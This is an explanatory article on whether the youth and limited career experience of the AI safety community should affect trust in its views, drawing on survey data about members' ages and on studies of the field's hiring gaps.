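# Youth and limited career experience in the AI safety community, and their effect on views about AI

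## The argument from youth and its premises

The AI safety community includes the people who research, fund, organise or campaign to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, as well as the effective altruist and rationalist circles many of them came from. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The rationalists are a mostly online community interested in reasoning better, and they were arguing about dangerous AI long before most academics took the subject seriously. Members of the AI safety community tend to be young, and many have had no earlier career in industry or government. Critics see this as a reason to discount the community's beliefs about AI, while defenders answer that young people see new things sooner.

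Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces AI alignment, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. A few established academics, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley, took up the subject, but most of their colleagues regarded it as fringe until recently. So the community built its own institutions. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years. Much of the community's funding comes from donors with EA ties, most prominently Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder. Some researchers publish first, or only, on the rationalist forum LessWrong. A new graduate can therefore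 get training, a grant and an audience without having worked outside the community.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises an outlook that many members of the community share: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, the resulting systems will quickly surpass the best humans at virtually every mental task, and the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. In this field, a person's "timeline" is their estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) or a similar milestone will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. Timelines vary even among people who take the prospect seriously. In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent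 than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%.

### Who makes the claim, and who answers it

The dispute flared up in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million. Coxon was 27, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Many of the early attacks on him concerned money and party politics (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*), but some concerned his CV. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, introduced him as having reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that lies about Coxon's time there were circulating.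 He also thought it absurd to call Coxon entry-level when Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, also argues from inexperience. He thinks the companies' staff know their technical specialty but sees little sign that they understand much about the wider world. He doubts, too, that "Doomers", his word for people who warn that AI will kill everyone, have any idea how to bring about change in the real world.

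Greenwood (2026) makes this argument through satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagining a country that puts new science graduates and eccentric bloggers in charge of drone safety. They worry about superintelligent dogs piloting drones while experienced aviation engineers sit unemployed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, offers a milder version from inside the field. Transformer quotes him as writing that some claims on LessWrong lead more established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which a beginner knows little but is very confident. Long experience is also used as a credential for rejecting fears of AI doom, as in the title of Lehmann's (2026) podcast interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

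These complaints are about experience and insularity, and Greenwood's would still apply if the bloggers were fifty. The claim that youth itself produces short timelines and alarm goes much further and needs its own evidence.

On the other side, Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, wrote that "young people tend to be most open to new ideas". This was an aside in a post about recruitment, explaining why organisers approach people early in their careers, and not a reply to critics. In the same passage, Leong gave another reason, that junior people have more time. If organisers recruit students because students have more time, the community will be young even if its ideas appeal equally to every age.

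### The argument in four steps

The critics above give the argument in fragments. With the missing premises filled in, it runs:

1. The AI safety community is young and short of career experience.
2. Youth or inexperience causes its distinctive views, such as its short timelines, its high estimates of danger and its choice of political strategy.
3. That cause does not track the truth: young or inexperienced people would come to hold these views whether or not they were correct.
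4. The views therefore deserve less trust than they would otherwise get.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument. People tend to say only that the community is young and leave the rest of the argument unstated. Youth alone doesn't discredit the community's views, since competitive gymnasts are also young and people don't doubt their knowledge of gymnastics.

The same form of argument can be made against the sceptics. Prominent doubters are often senior people with long careers. Age makes them slow to revise their opinions, and abandoning their picture of intelligence could damage the reputations they built on it. Neither pressure depends on whether AI is dangerous, so their doubts deserve less trust. This argument resembles Planck's principle, the claim that new scientific ideas win because their older opponents die, not because anyone persuades them.

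Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, comes close to this mirror argument. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, lists statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubted that AI would improve much on the systems of the day, and concludes that Pinker is "just being stubborn". But the charge rests on those statements and would apply equally to a 25-year-old who had made them. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, replied partly by pointing to *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. Its single most likely year was by then about six weeks away, though Pinker acknowledged that its authors' median dates were somewhat later. Both men were arguing about track records, which seem a much better guide to reliability than age.

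Anyone who uses the mirror argument has the same burden of proof as the critics. They must show that the sceptics really are older, that age or career stakes cause their doubts, and that the doubts would persist even if the danger were real. A defender who rejects the argument from youth as an unfair personal attack must reject the mirror argument too.

If young people are more open to new ideas, as Leong suggests, then youth does help to explain why the community holds its views, which is what the critics say. But people who are open to new ideas can take up false ones as well as true ones, so Leong's remark counts in the community's favour only if its young members have also been good at telling the two apart. Leong and the critics could therefore agree that youth has influenced the community's views and still disagree about whether it leads people towards the truth.

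### Age, cohort, career experience and tenure

"Young and inexperienced" combines several things that don't always occur together. Career experience means years of paid professional work of any kind. Tenure means years spent in the AI safety community itself. A cohort is a group of people who were born or joined a field in the same period and were therefore shaped by the same events. Four invented people, described as of 2026, illustrate the differences.

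| Person | Age | Career experience | Tenure | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 45 | 22 years | 1 year | Electrical engineer at power companies, then AI safety |
| Ines | 45 | 20 years | 20 years | Every job at a community organisation |
| Tomasz | 26 | 8 years | 1 year | Navy technician from 18, then AI safety |
| Dev | 26 | 4 years | 6 years | Student group at 20, then research posts in the community |

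Critics who say the community is too young presumably have people like Dev in mind, but Dev has been thinking about AI risk six times as long as Carol. A survey that recorded only ages would not distinguish Dev from Tomasz, who has spent seven years inside a large government institution, the kind of background the critics find missing. Ines is middle-aged and has two decades of career experience, but she has never worked outside the community. If the problem is insularity, she is the most affected of them, and neither her age nor her years of work would reveal it.

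The year someone joined the community is a further complication. Carol and Tomasz both joined in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots. Ines joined in 2006, when the case for concern rested almost wholly on philosophical argument. Carol and Tomasz might well think alike because they joined at the same time, despite being 19 years apart in age.

Birth cohort is harder to separate from age, because in any single survey, a person's birth year determines their age. Suppose people Dev's age expect AGI sooner than people Carol's age. Youth may be the reason, in which case Dev's timeline should lengthen as he gets older. Or growing up with fast-changing computers may have permanently shaped his views, in which case he will still think this way at 45. Surveying the same people over many years can help, but it can't fully separate the two effects, because a striking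 new model can shift everyone's timeline at once.

### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as settling whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though reveries are a poor guide to chemistry.

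The origin of a belief does matter when the evidence for it is that somebody holds it. Suppose a man thinks the room is at 20 degrees because a thermometer reads 20, and then learns that the needle has been stuck there for years. The room may still be at 20 degrees, but the thermometer no longer gives him a reason to think so.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a successful debunking can achieve. Take a reader who gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI poses a severe danger soon, and who then hears that a group of young researchers is alarmed. Say that such a group would be alarmed with probability 80% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. (All these figures are invented.) The reader's estimate should rise to

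(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

If youth made the group 80% likely to be alarmed whether or not the danger was real, the estimate would stay at 10%. If youth distorted their judgement without destroying it, so that they were 80% likely to be alarmed if the danger was real and 60% likely if it was not, the estimate would be about 13%. Even if the critics were completely right about the effect of youth, the estimate would therefore only return to 10%. To push it lower, they would have to make the implausible case that young people are more likely to be alarmed when there is no danger than when there is.

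All of this concerns testimony, where the listener relies on the speaker's judgement. An argument or measurement that other people can check does not depend on who put it forward. Williams, for example, cites figures from the evaluation group METR on how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer software tasks, and readers can examine those figures without knowing anyone's age.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes an exchange that contains both kinds of consideration. Patel, a podcaster, had forecast superintelligence by 2030. A reader who used AI every day in a real job, and saw nothing of the sort, asked whether Patel had such a job. Patel conceded that this was debatable. He then argued that AI research, like mathematics, offers many measurable targets, so AI could improve quickly there while remaining poor at most other work. Patel's employment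 has no bearing on whether that argument is right, but the reader's observations have some, because people who use AI at work all day see firsthand what it can do there.

Since Coxon's resignation, both sides have often argued against claims by pointing to where they came from. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's extinction claim preposterous and attributed it to the influence of his former workplace. That would be the genetic fallacy if it were offered as disproof, but it is a legitimate way to explain why someone holds a view that is mistaken on other grounds, and Hamiel does set out to answer Coxon's statements directly. On the other side, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traces much of the hostility towards people who warn about AI to industry insiders and political groups, while acknowledging that well-funded groups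 promote the warnings too. A financial or political motive is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but it cannot show that the claim is false.

### What would test each step

Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, guessed that the median age of the AI company staff and researchers at one Berkeley conference was around 30. The figure matters less than the group it is compared with. The community is sure to look young beside the whole workforce. A comparison with AI engineers who do not share the community's alarm would be more informative, because if they are just as young, youth cannot explain the disagreement. A survey would also need to ask about jobs outside the community and account for differences between people who respond and people who don't.

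The causal claim is harder to test. One check is for a composition effect, meaning the part of the gap in average views between the community and other AI experts that comes from their different mix of ages. If the gap closes when researchers compare people of the same age, that supports the critics. If it remains, something else is producing it. One possibility is a selection effect, in which people who are already worried are more likely to join. Asking members what they believed before they joined would help to test this. Another is familiarity with the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. Bostrom and Russell show that an established academic can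 hold these concerns, but two examples can't refute a claim about tendencies.

To test whether youth or inexperience leads people away from the truth, researchers need forecasts with known outcomes, sorted by the forecaster's age and career. Comparing the community's overall record with that of its critics is a start, and Williams thinks the community has a better record on AI capabilities than many of them. But this comparison does not show whether the community's older members did better than its younger ones, and it is of little use for judging forecasts of extinction, on which nobody has a record.

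How far to reduce trust then depends on the question. In Coxon's case, Marcus sensibly separates what Coxon was in a position to report, such as what people inside the companies think, from what lay outside his expertise. The same distinction applies to the wider community. Dev, who works with new models every day, might be excellent at predicting what next year's models will do but poor at predicting how a Senate committee will react to them.

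## How old the community is

There is no complete list of people in the AI safety community, so nobody can draw a random sample of it. Estimates of its age come from surveys of the EA and rationalist circles around it, one survey of alignment researchers, and MATS, a training programme. By these estimates, most people are in their twenties or thirties, but the groups differ considerably, and the people closest to technical research appear to be the youngest.

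The EA Survey has collected ages since 2014, and 2,078 people took part in its 2024 edition. Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong readers, on and off, since 2009. The 2011 round had 1,090 respondents (Alexander, *2011 Survey Results*). Alexander also surveys readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers 5,975 of them.

Two sources focus more closely on the people who do the research. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on two 2024 surveys, one answered by about 125 alignment researchers and the other by about 250 EAs who did no technical alignment work. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd gave the ages of MATS fellows.

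| Group | Year | People | How they came to be counted | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey | 2014 | At least 863 | Volunteered | Mean 27.4, median 25 |
| EA Survey | 2024 | 2,078 | Volunteered | Mean 32.4, median 31 |
| LessWrong census | 2011 | 1,090 | Volunteered | Mean 27 |
| LessWrong census | 2022 | 186 | Volunteered | Mean 30.1, median 28 |
| LessWrong census | 2023 | 552 | Volunteered, mostly after seeing it on the site | Mean 30.5, median 29 |
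| LessWrong census | 2024 | 274 | Volunteered | Mean 32, median 31 |
| Astral Codex Ten readers | 2025 | 5,975 | Volunteered | Mean 37.6 |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | 2024 | About 125 | Answered posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum | Most under 30 |
| MATS fellows | 2026 | Not stated | Won a place on the programme | Median 27 |

The Astral Codex Ten mean comes from *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a comparison of the blog's readers with the American public by the organiser of the recent LessWrong censuses. It also gives a median of exactly 40, which deserves less weight. Astral Codex Ten rounded every age in its public data to the nearest ten years to protect anonymity, so readers aged 36 and 44 both appear as 40. If the comparison used that data, as the round number suggests, the true median could be anywhere from about 35 to 45. The mean should be more reliable,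 because the errors from rounding up and down mostly cancel out.

### Who answers the surveys

The EA Survey's organisers say they can't tell how well their respondents represent the movement, because no one knows its true composition. They suspect that less committed members are less likely to answer. Participation also fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, and the organisers could match only about a quarter of the 2022 respondents to a response in 2024. Some of the others may have left the movement, while some may have skipped the survey or used a different email address. The average age in the survey can therefore change because different people answered, even if the movement has not changed.

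The LessWrong census shows how large this effect can be. The median age of respondents rose by two years between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. The organiser put less effort into publicising the 2024 round, and the number of respondents halved. First-time respondents fell from 349 to 119, while returning respondents fell only from 166 to 140. The share who were students dropped from 26% to 19%. Most of the rise in age was probably due to the loss of newcomers.

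Even a perfect survey of LessWrong's readers would not measure the age of people who work on AI safety. In 2024, only 15% of respondents worked or studied in AI, and 10% had non-profit jobs. In the 2023 survey, more than 40% had never posted even a comment. Alexander had the same problem in 2011 and could confirm that only 519 of the 1,090 respondents posted on the site.

Astral Codex Ten's readers are even more loosely connected to AI safety. In the comparison with the public, 35% of them were "not at all" or "not very" worried about existential risk from AI, the risk that it causes human extinction or something comparably final. A 58-year-old who reads the blog for its essays on psychiatry, for example, would raise the survey's average age without having any connection to AI safety.

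AE Studio, which has its own alignment research agenda, surveyed a more relevant group. It offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, and only researchers with current grant funding for alignment work were eligible. Respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, among others, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. But AE Studio also lists MATS, AI Safety Camp and the Astra Fellowship among the respondents' organisations, so some of the sample were probably trainees. Its breakdown of the donations includes only 93 part-time or full-time researchers, about three-quarters of the sample. The others may not have qualified, or may not have chosen a charity.

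Recruiting through two forums probably made the sample somewhat younger than the community as a whole. A senior researcher at an AI company who seldom reads LessWrong was less likely to see the invitation than a new fellow at a training programme. The size of this bias is unknown.

Less is known about the ages of people who do political work on AI. AE Studio's questionnaire for researchers covered only technical work, so anyone working on AI policy or campaigning belonged, if anywhere, in its EA sample, alongside people working on global health and animal welfare. Most of that sample was over 30. This is a reason to think the EA Survey overstates the age of technical researchers, but little can be inferred from it about the age of the people who lobby governments about AI. Critics who blame the community's political mistakes on youth are therefore making a claim about the members whose ages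 are least certain.

### Why the community is young

A group's average age is the average age at which its members joined plus the average time they have been in it. Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey first got involved at 26.7 on average, so they had been involved for an average of a little under six years. Half had joined by age 24.

The best evidence on the age at which people join AI safety research comes from MATS. According to MATS (2026), the programme has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and about 80% of its alumni now work in the field. A more recent MATS figure, covering everyone who took part before 2026, is 75%. Its fellows' ages are therefore a reasonable guide to when many researchers enter the field. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow was 27 and that ages ranged from 18 to somewhere between 55 and 60. The typical fellow was thus several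 years older than a new graduate, although about 20% had not yet finished a bachelor's degree. About 15% already had a doctorate.

Staff may be older than fellows. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations were short of senior researchers, so the people they hire may be older than the people who apply.

MATS describes its fellows as including senior researchers from industry and senior policymakers as well as undergraduates. The research organisation GovAI offers similar placements in AI governance, which its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes as open to early-career people and to established professionals who are new to the subject. Both programmes are open to older people, but they take about three months, which a 24-year-old between degrees can usually spare more easily than a 45-year-old with a job, a mortgage and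 children at school.

Rapid growth also keeps the average age down, because new arrivals make up so much of the total. Suppose that a field grows by the same factor, g, every year and that nobody leaves. The share of its members who have been there for at least t years is then g^(−t). Roughly 40% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample had been involved for two or more years, which gives

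g^(−2) = 0.40, so g ≈ 1.58.

A field with this mix of newcomers and veterans would be growing by about 58% a year, and its members would have joined a little over two years ago on average. If they typically joined at 27, as MATS fellows do, they would now be about 29. That fits AE Studio's finding that most were under 30 and is close to Pariser's guess of around 30 for the people at one Berkeley conference. The calculation is rough, because some people leave and the sample was not random, but growth this fast is plausible. Kidd said that MATS had doubled in size every year, that the non-profit FAR AI was doubling, and that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling.

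As long as the field keeps growing like this and newcomers are no older than before, the average age hardly changes, even as the field gets older. Existing members age by a year every year, but enough new 27-year-olds join to offset this. If recruitment stopped and nobody left, the average would rise by a year every year.

### The effect of recruiting at universities

Student groups are the usual explanation for the community's youth, and they must account for some of it. If half of a movement's newcomers joined through a university group at 21 and the other half joined at 32 after hearing about it elsewhere, the average joining age would be 26.5, very close to the EA figure. If the movement then closed its university groups and changed nothing else, the average would rise to 32, even though the ideas would appeal to older people exactly as much as before.

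In the EA Survey, 23% of respondents were still students in 2024. Almost 30% had attended a university ranked in the world's top 25, most commonly Oxford, Cambridge or Harvard. The survey's organisers think this is partly because EA groups do more outreach at such universities.

Universities can't fully explain the community's youth. In the EA Survey's older cohorts, people were about 25 on average when they first got involved, and in recent cohorts they were about 28, which the organisers note is well above the age of a typical undergraduate. Other routes into the community can also favour the young. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28% of respondents had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and it was still the most common route among people who had arrived within the previous five years. Readers who grew up with Harry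 Potter seem more likely to pick it up than older people.

The shortage of older members is therefore weak evidence that the ideas appeal less to older people. To test this, a researcher would have to present the ideas to people of different ages and compare their responses.

### Younger than whom?

The community is younger than the general public. In the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, the mean age was 50.0, over 12 years above the mean for Astral Codex Ten readers and almost 18 above the mean for EAs. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* used AI-written code for much of its analysis and advises readers to be suspicious of it, but a gap this large is unlikely to be a coding mistake.

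The public includes a great many pensioners, though, and nobody expects a profession to be as old as the public. Of the General Social Survey's respondents, 24.1% were retired, against 4.3% of Astral Codex Ten readers. Suppose, for a rough adjustment, that retired people in both surveys were 72 on average. The mean for everyone else would be

(50.0 − 0.241 × 72) / 0.759 ≈ 43 for the public, and

(37.6 − 0.043 × 72) / 0.957 ≈ 36 for the blog's readers.

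Removing retired people shrinks the gap from about 12 years to about seven. The EA Survey's mean age of 32.4 would still be more than ten years below the public's, and AE Studio's alignment researchers would be further below it.

People who do similar work elsewhere would make a fairer comparison. For technical researchers, the nearest equivalent is probably doctoral students in machine learning. Someone who starts a doctorate at 23 and takes five years finishes at 28, so a group made up mainly of doctoral students will have a median age in the twenties. A 27-year-old MATS fellow would be within the usual age range of such a group, and the 15% of fellows who already have a doctorate would be among its older members.

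But a university laboratory also has a professor and usually some postdoctoral researchers. When critics call the community young, they are often complaining more about the shortage of 50-year-olds to supervise than about the number of 27-year-olds. The complaint can't be assessed from a median age, because two fields can have the same median and very different numbers of senior people. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 51% of respondents were under 30, 35% were in their thirties, and 14% were 40 or older. Those respondents were readers, and the proportions among staff could be quite different.

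For the community's other work, technology company employees and US congressional aides would be natural comparisons. Both groups have a reputation for being young, but none of these surveys covered them. If the typical engineer or aide is around 30, the community is about as old as its members' jobs would suggest, but if the typical age is closer to 40, the community is unusually young for those jobs.

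The evidence supports the claim that the community is much younger than the public, but not yet the claim that it is unusually young for this kind of work. The second claim looks doubtful for technical researchers, who seem to be about as old as advanced doctoral students or recent PhD graduates. It could easily be true or false for policy staff and campaigners.

### How fast it is ageing

In the EA Survey, which gives the clearest trend, the mean age rose by five years and the median by six between 2014 and 2024. The movement therefore aged about half as fast as it would have if no one had joined or left. At this pace, the mean would reach 40 in about 2039.

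About two-thirds of the increase comes from members having been involved for longer, and the other third from people joining at an older age. If the people who answered in 2014 had joined at about 25, the average for the early cohorts, they had been involved for a little over two years on average. By 2024, the average time since joining was 5.7 years and the average joining age was 26.7. This estimate of the split is only approximate, because the joining ages for the early cohorts come from people who were still answering surveys years later, and those who had left by then may have joined at different ages.

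LessWrong's readers are ageing more slowly. Their mean age rose from 27 in 2011 to 30.5 in 2023, or about 0.3 years per year. The jump in 2024 is too unreliable to add much. The share of respondents in their twenties fell from about 60% in 2011, according to *2022 Survey Results*, to 43% in 2023. The same post suggests that LessWrong is probably a community that people find and then "age out of". If so, a selection effect partly explains the low average age, because older members leave and no longer appear in the data.

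No comparable series exists for AI safety researchers, and the little evidence available does not point to rapid ageing. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 20% had a doctorate. Kidd's figure for fellows in 2026 was about 15%. The alumni had more time to finish their degrees, and those who replied may not be typical, so the comparison does not prove that MATS fellows are getting younger, but it gives no sign that the intake is becoming more senior. With teams doubling or tripling each year, the average age of researchers will probably stay close to the age at which people enter the field until growth slows or employers recruit many more mid-career people.

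## What career experience members have and lack

The published results of the community's own surveys are of limited use for measuring career experience because they give respondents' current occupations but not their past ones.

In the 2024 EA Survey, 56.7% of respondents worked full time, 11.4% worked part time and 11.7% were self-employed, and some of the 23% who were students also had jobs. The full-time share was up from 48.6% in 2020, while the share of undergraduates fell from 17.7% to 9.4%. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 40% of respondents did for-profit work, 10% did non-profit work, 9.8% were self-employed, 3.3% worked for governments and 2.9% taught at universities.

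Most people in these circles therefore have jobs, contrary to the popular picture of a student movement. But these figures don't show earlier jobs, so a civil servant who resigned last month to join an AI safety charity would appear only as a non-profit worker. Nobody seems to know what share of AI safety staff have had an earlier career.

Studies of hiring fill part of the gap by asking employers what kinds of people they can't find. The results show what employers want but not what members believe, since an organisation can struggle to find a finance director whether its staff expect AGI in three years or in thirty. A shortage also doesn't prove that experience is rarer in AI safety than in other fields, because any field that grows by more than half each year will struggle to find senior people.

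The most detailed study is by MATS Research, which conducted 23 interviews in late 2025 across companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose them from its own knowledge of the field, concentrated on technical work, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Zurek, a newcomer with four months in the field, reviewed about three years of posts on hiring for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and added five interviews with senior operations staff. Much of that material came from MATS, so where the two agree, the review is not independent confirmation.

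### How senior the vacancies are

On 17 June 2026, eight AI safety organisations had a total of 69 vacancies. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), 46% of these had explicitly senior titles. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "fellow", or the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience.

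The count of senior vacancies is less striking than it looks, because any title containing "manager", "lead" or "founding" counted as senior, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026). Three organisations (Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research) supplied 51 of the 69 vacancies, and GovAI and Redwood Research were not yet in the data, according to the project's *Coverage roster* (2026). Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four, which someone who started work at 22 could meet at 26.

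By contrast, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that most of the AI jobs on its widely used board asked for either one to four or five to nine years of experience, with fewer at the senior and entry levels. The two counts are compatible, because a "research lead" post that asks for six years is senior by title and mid-career by years. Both organisations warn that employers often fill senior posts without advertising them, so advertisements are a poor measure of demand for experienced people. 80,000 Hours adds that employers frequently say they would love to hire people with many years or even decades of experience.

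### Technical industry work

The wider community's most common career experience is probably in the computing industry. In the LessWrong census, 36.7% of respondents worked or studied in practical computing, such as programming, and another 15% in AI.

Employers are short of people who have worked on large commercial systems. At the leading AI companies, some safety staff explore new methods and others build those methods into products. The second group has to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS Research concluded that nobody can study this work outside the companies and that it takes senior engineering skills, which people usually develop over years in industry. The companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ, so a fellow fresh from a three-month programme has little chance of getting one.

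AI tools seem to be widening this gap. The interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and produce tangled code that someone has to rewrite. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

The community is also weak in information security skills. Zurek found very few programmes that teach them, and cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for such skills.

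### Academic research

About 9% of respondents to the LessWrong census had a PhD, compared with about 15% of MATS fellows. Employers, however, complain most about a shortage of people who can supervise research, and MATS Research attributes most of the field's hiring trouble to this shortage. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of mentoring drops. Organisations with no supervisors to spare look for people who can choose their own projects and work alone from the start, and they turn away promising juniors even when they have the money to hire them.

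A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* puts the number of people working on existential risks from AI at between 1,100 and a few thousand, so one year's fellows might be as numerous as the whole field. The 2024 survey by AE Studio implied that the number of alignment researchers was growing by about 58% a year. At that rate, the share with at least five years' tenure would be

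1.58^(−5) ≈ 10%.

If the field had 3,000 people, about 300 would be veterans by this standard, and each would have seven or eight of the year's fellows to supervise on top of the juniors they already managed. The true ratio could be much better, because people with less tenure can also supervise, as can university professors.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that so few people have five years of experience in AI safety that employers will accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere, provided the candidate cares about the problem. But academics from other fields have trouble proving themselves. Employers interviewed by MATS Research gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because they thought professors praise all their students, but trusted recommendations from AI safety researchers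 they knew.

Some of the missing supervisors are research managers, who keep other people's projects on track. Zurek argues that they are among the hardest staff to find, and that a mediocre researcher can be very good at the job.

### Government and policy

Few people in the wider community work in government. The LessWrong figure of 3.3% represents nine people. More intend to work there. Among the most engaged respondents to the EA Survey, 12.8% named government and policy as their main career strategy for having an impact, compared with 7.2% of the less engaged. These answers describe plans, so they may include young people who have never worked in government.

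Employers in AI governance told MATS Research that the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. The interviewees thought that people could learn much of this only by working in government. However, MATS held fewer interviews on governance than on technical research. Zurek's review found almost no public information about what governance organisations need, though its unpublished data pointed to a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who understand both policy and the technology. The evidence that the community lacks this experience is therefore thin, although critics and members often treat the claim as obvious.

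Inexperience is easier to document among grantmakers. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 of them work on AI safety worldwide and that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would distribute an average of $5 million to $10 million. Many are junior. Critics inside the community have also complained that those who fund policy work have seldom done any advocacy.

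An unnamed grantmaker in the review, who had started the job young, defended hiring young people for it. The grantmaker argued that senior people are needed more in other work and that experienced outsiders sometimes turn out badly. Sound values and initiative don't depend on experience, so in the grantmaker's view it is usually better to hire a young person and give them time to learn. The grantmaker added that political work gives such slow and ambiguous feedback that even advocates can't tell which of their efforts reduced the danger, as their frequent disagreements show.

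The point about feedback is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the plan to let young grantmakers learn on the job. If advocates learn little from years of direct contact with politics, grantmakers, who have less contact with it, should learn even less. Advocates also get quick feedback on smaller matters, such as whether an official will return a call or whether a bill has the votes to leave committee. A funder who knows nothing about these matters will struggle to judge a proposal that depends on them. None of this shows whether funders' inexperience has led to bad strategy.

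### Running organisations

The evidence is weakest on management experience. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered 25 attendees of a meeting of EA leaders and seven other organisations. Respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for, but they were answering for EA as a whole, not for AI safety.

Zurek reports that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are particularly scarce, and a missing head of operations can stop an organisation from hiring anyone else. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in AI risk. Organisations can usually recruit accountants and lawyers from outside, but they prefer insiders to run programmes. Leaders tend to come from research, partly because the community gives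 researchers more status than managers, whereas most companies do the opposite. The review found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

Two career-changers interviewed senior staff at a handful of organisations. They were trying to enter the field themselves, and say this biased them towards seeing a problem. One participant described researchers who had become managers out of duty. The interviewers also heard about a six-year-old organisation that had no written record of how it had made its decisions, so a member of staff had to contact former employees to reconstruct them. But a leader at a small, well-established research organisation said hiring for operations was not one of its main challenges, because a referral had recently solved the problem.

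### What keeps experienced people out

Plenty of experienced people want to join. The same two interviewers later spoke to 18 professionals who had made serious efforts to enter AI safety and to seven leaders and recruiters inside it. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' work experience, in fields including technology, policy, law and operations, called it the most complicated career change they had attempted. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Employers report a talent shortage while turning away people who seem good enough to hire. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified to advance.

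Referrals explain part of this. In the first set of interviews, four participants said that they most often hired through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. MATS Research heard that this is because an organisation with no spare supervisors can't risk a bad hire, so it wants to have worked with the candidate already or to hear from a trusted colleague who has. The shortage of senior people therefore helps to perpetuate itself, because it makes employers cautious and so more likely to hire people they already know.

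Outsiders also struggle to show that they would fit in. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* attributes many early rejections of people with the right skills to a lack of "context", or familiarity with the field. Three of the organisations interviewed admitted that they found it hard to judge credentials from elsewhere, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested whether applicants had attended the community's events and knew its vocabulary. Some employers may even see the experience the community lacks as a drawback. One public health specialist who had worked for more than 20 years, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety.

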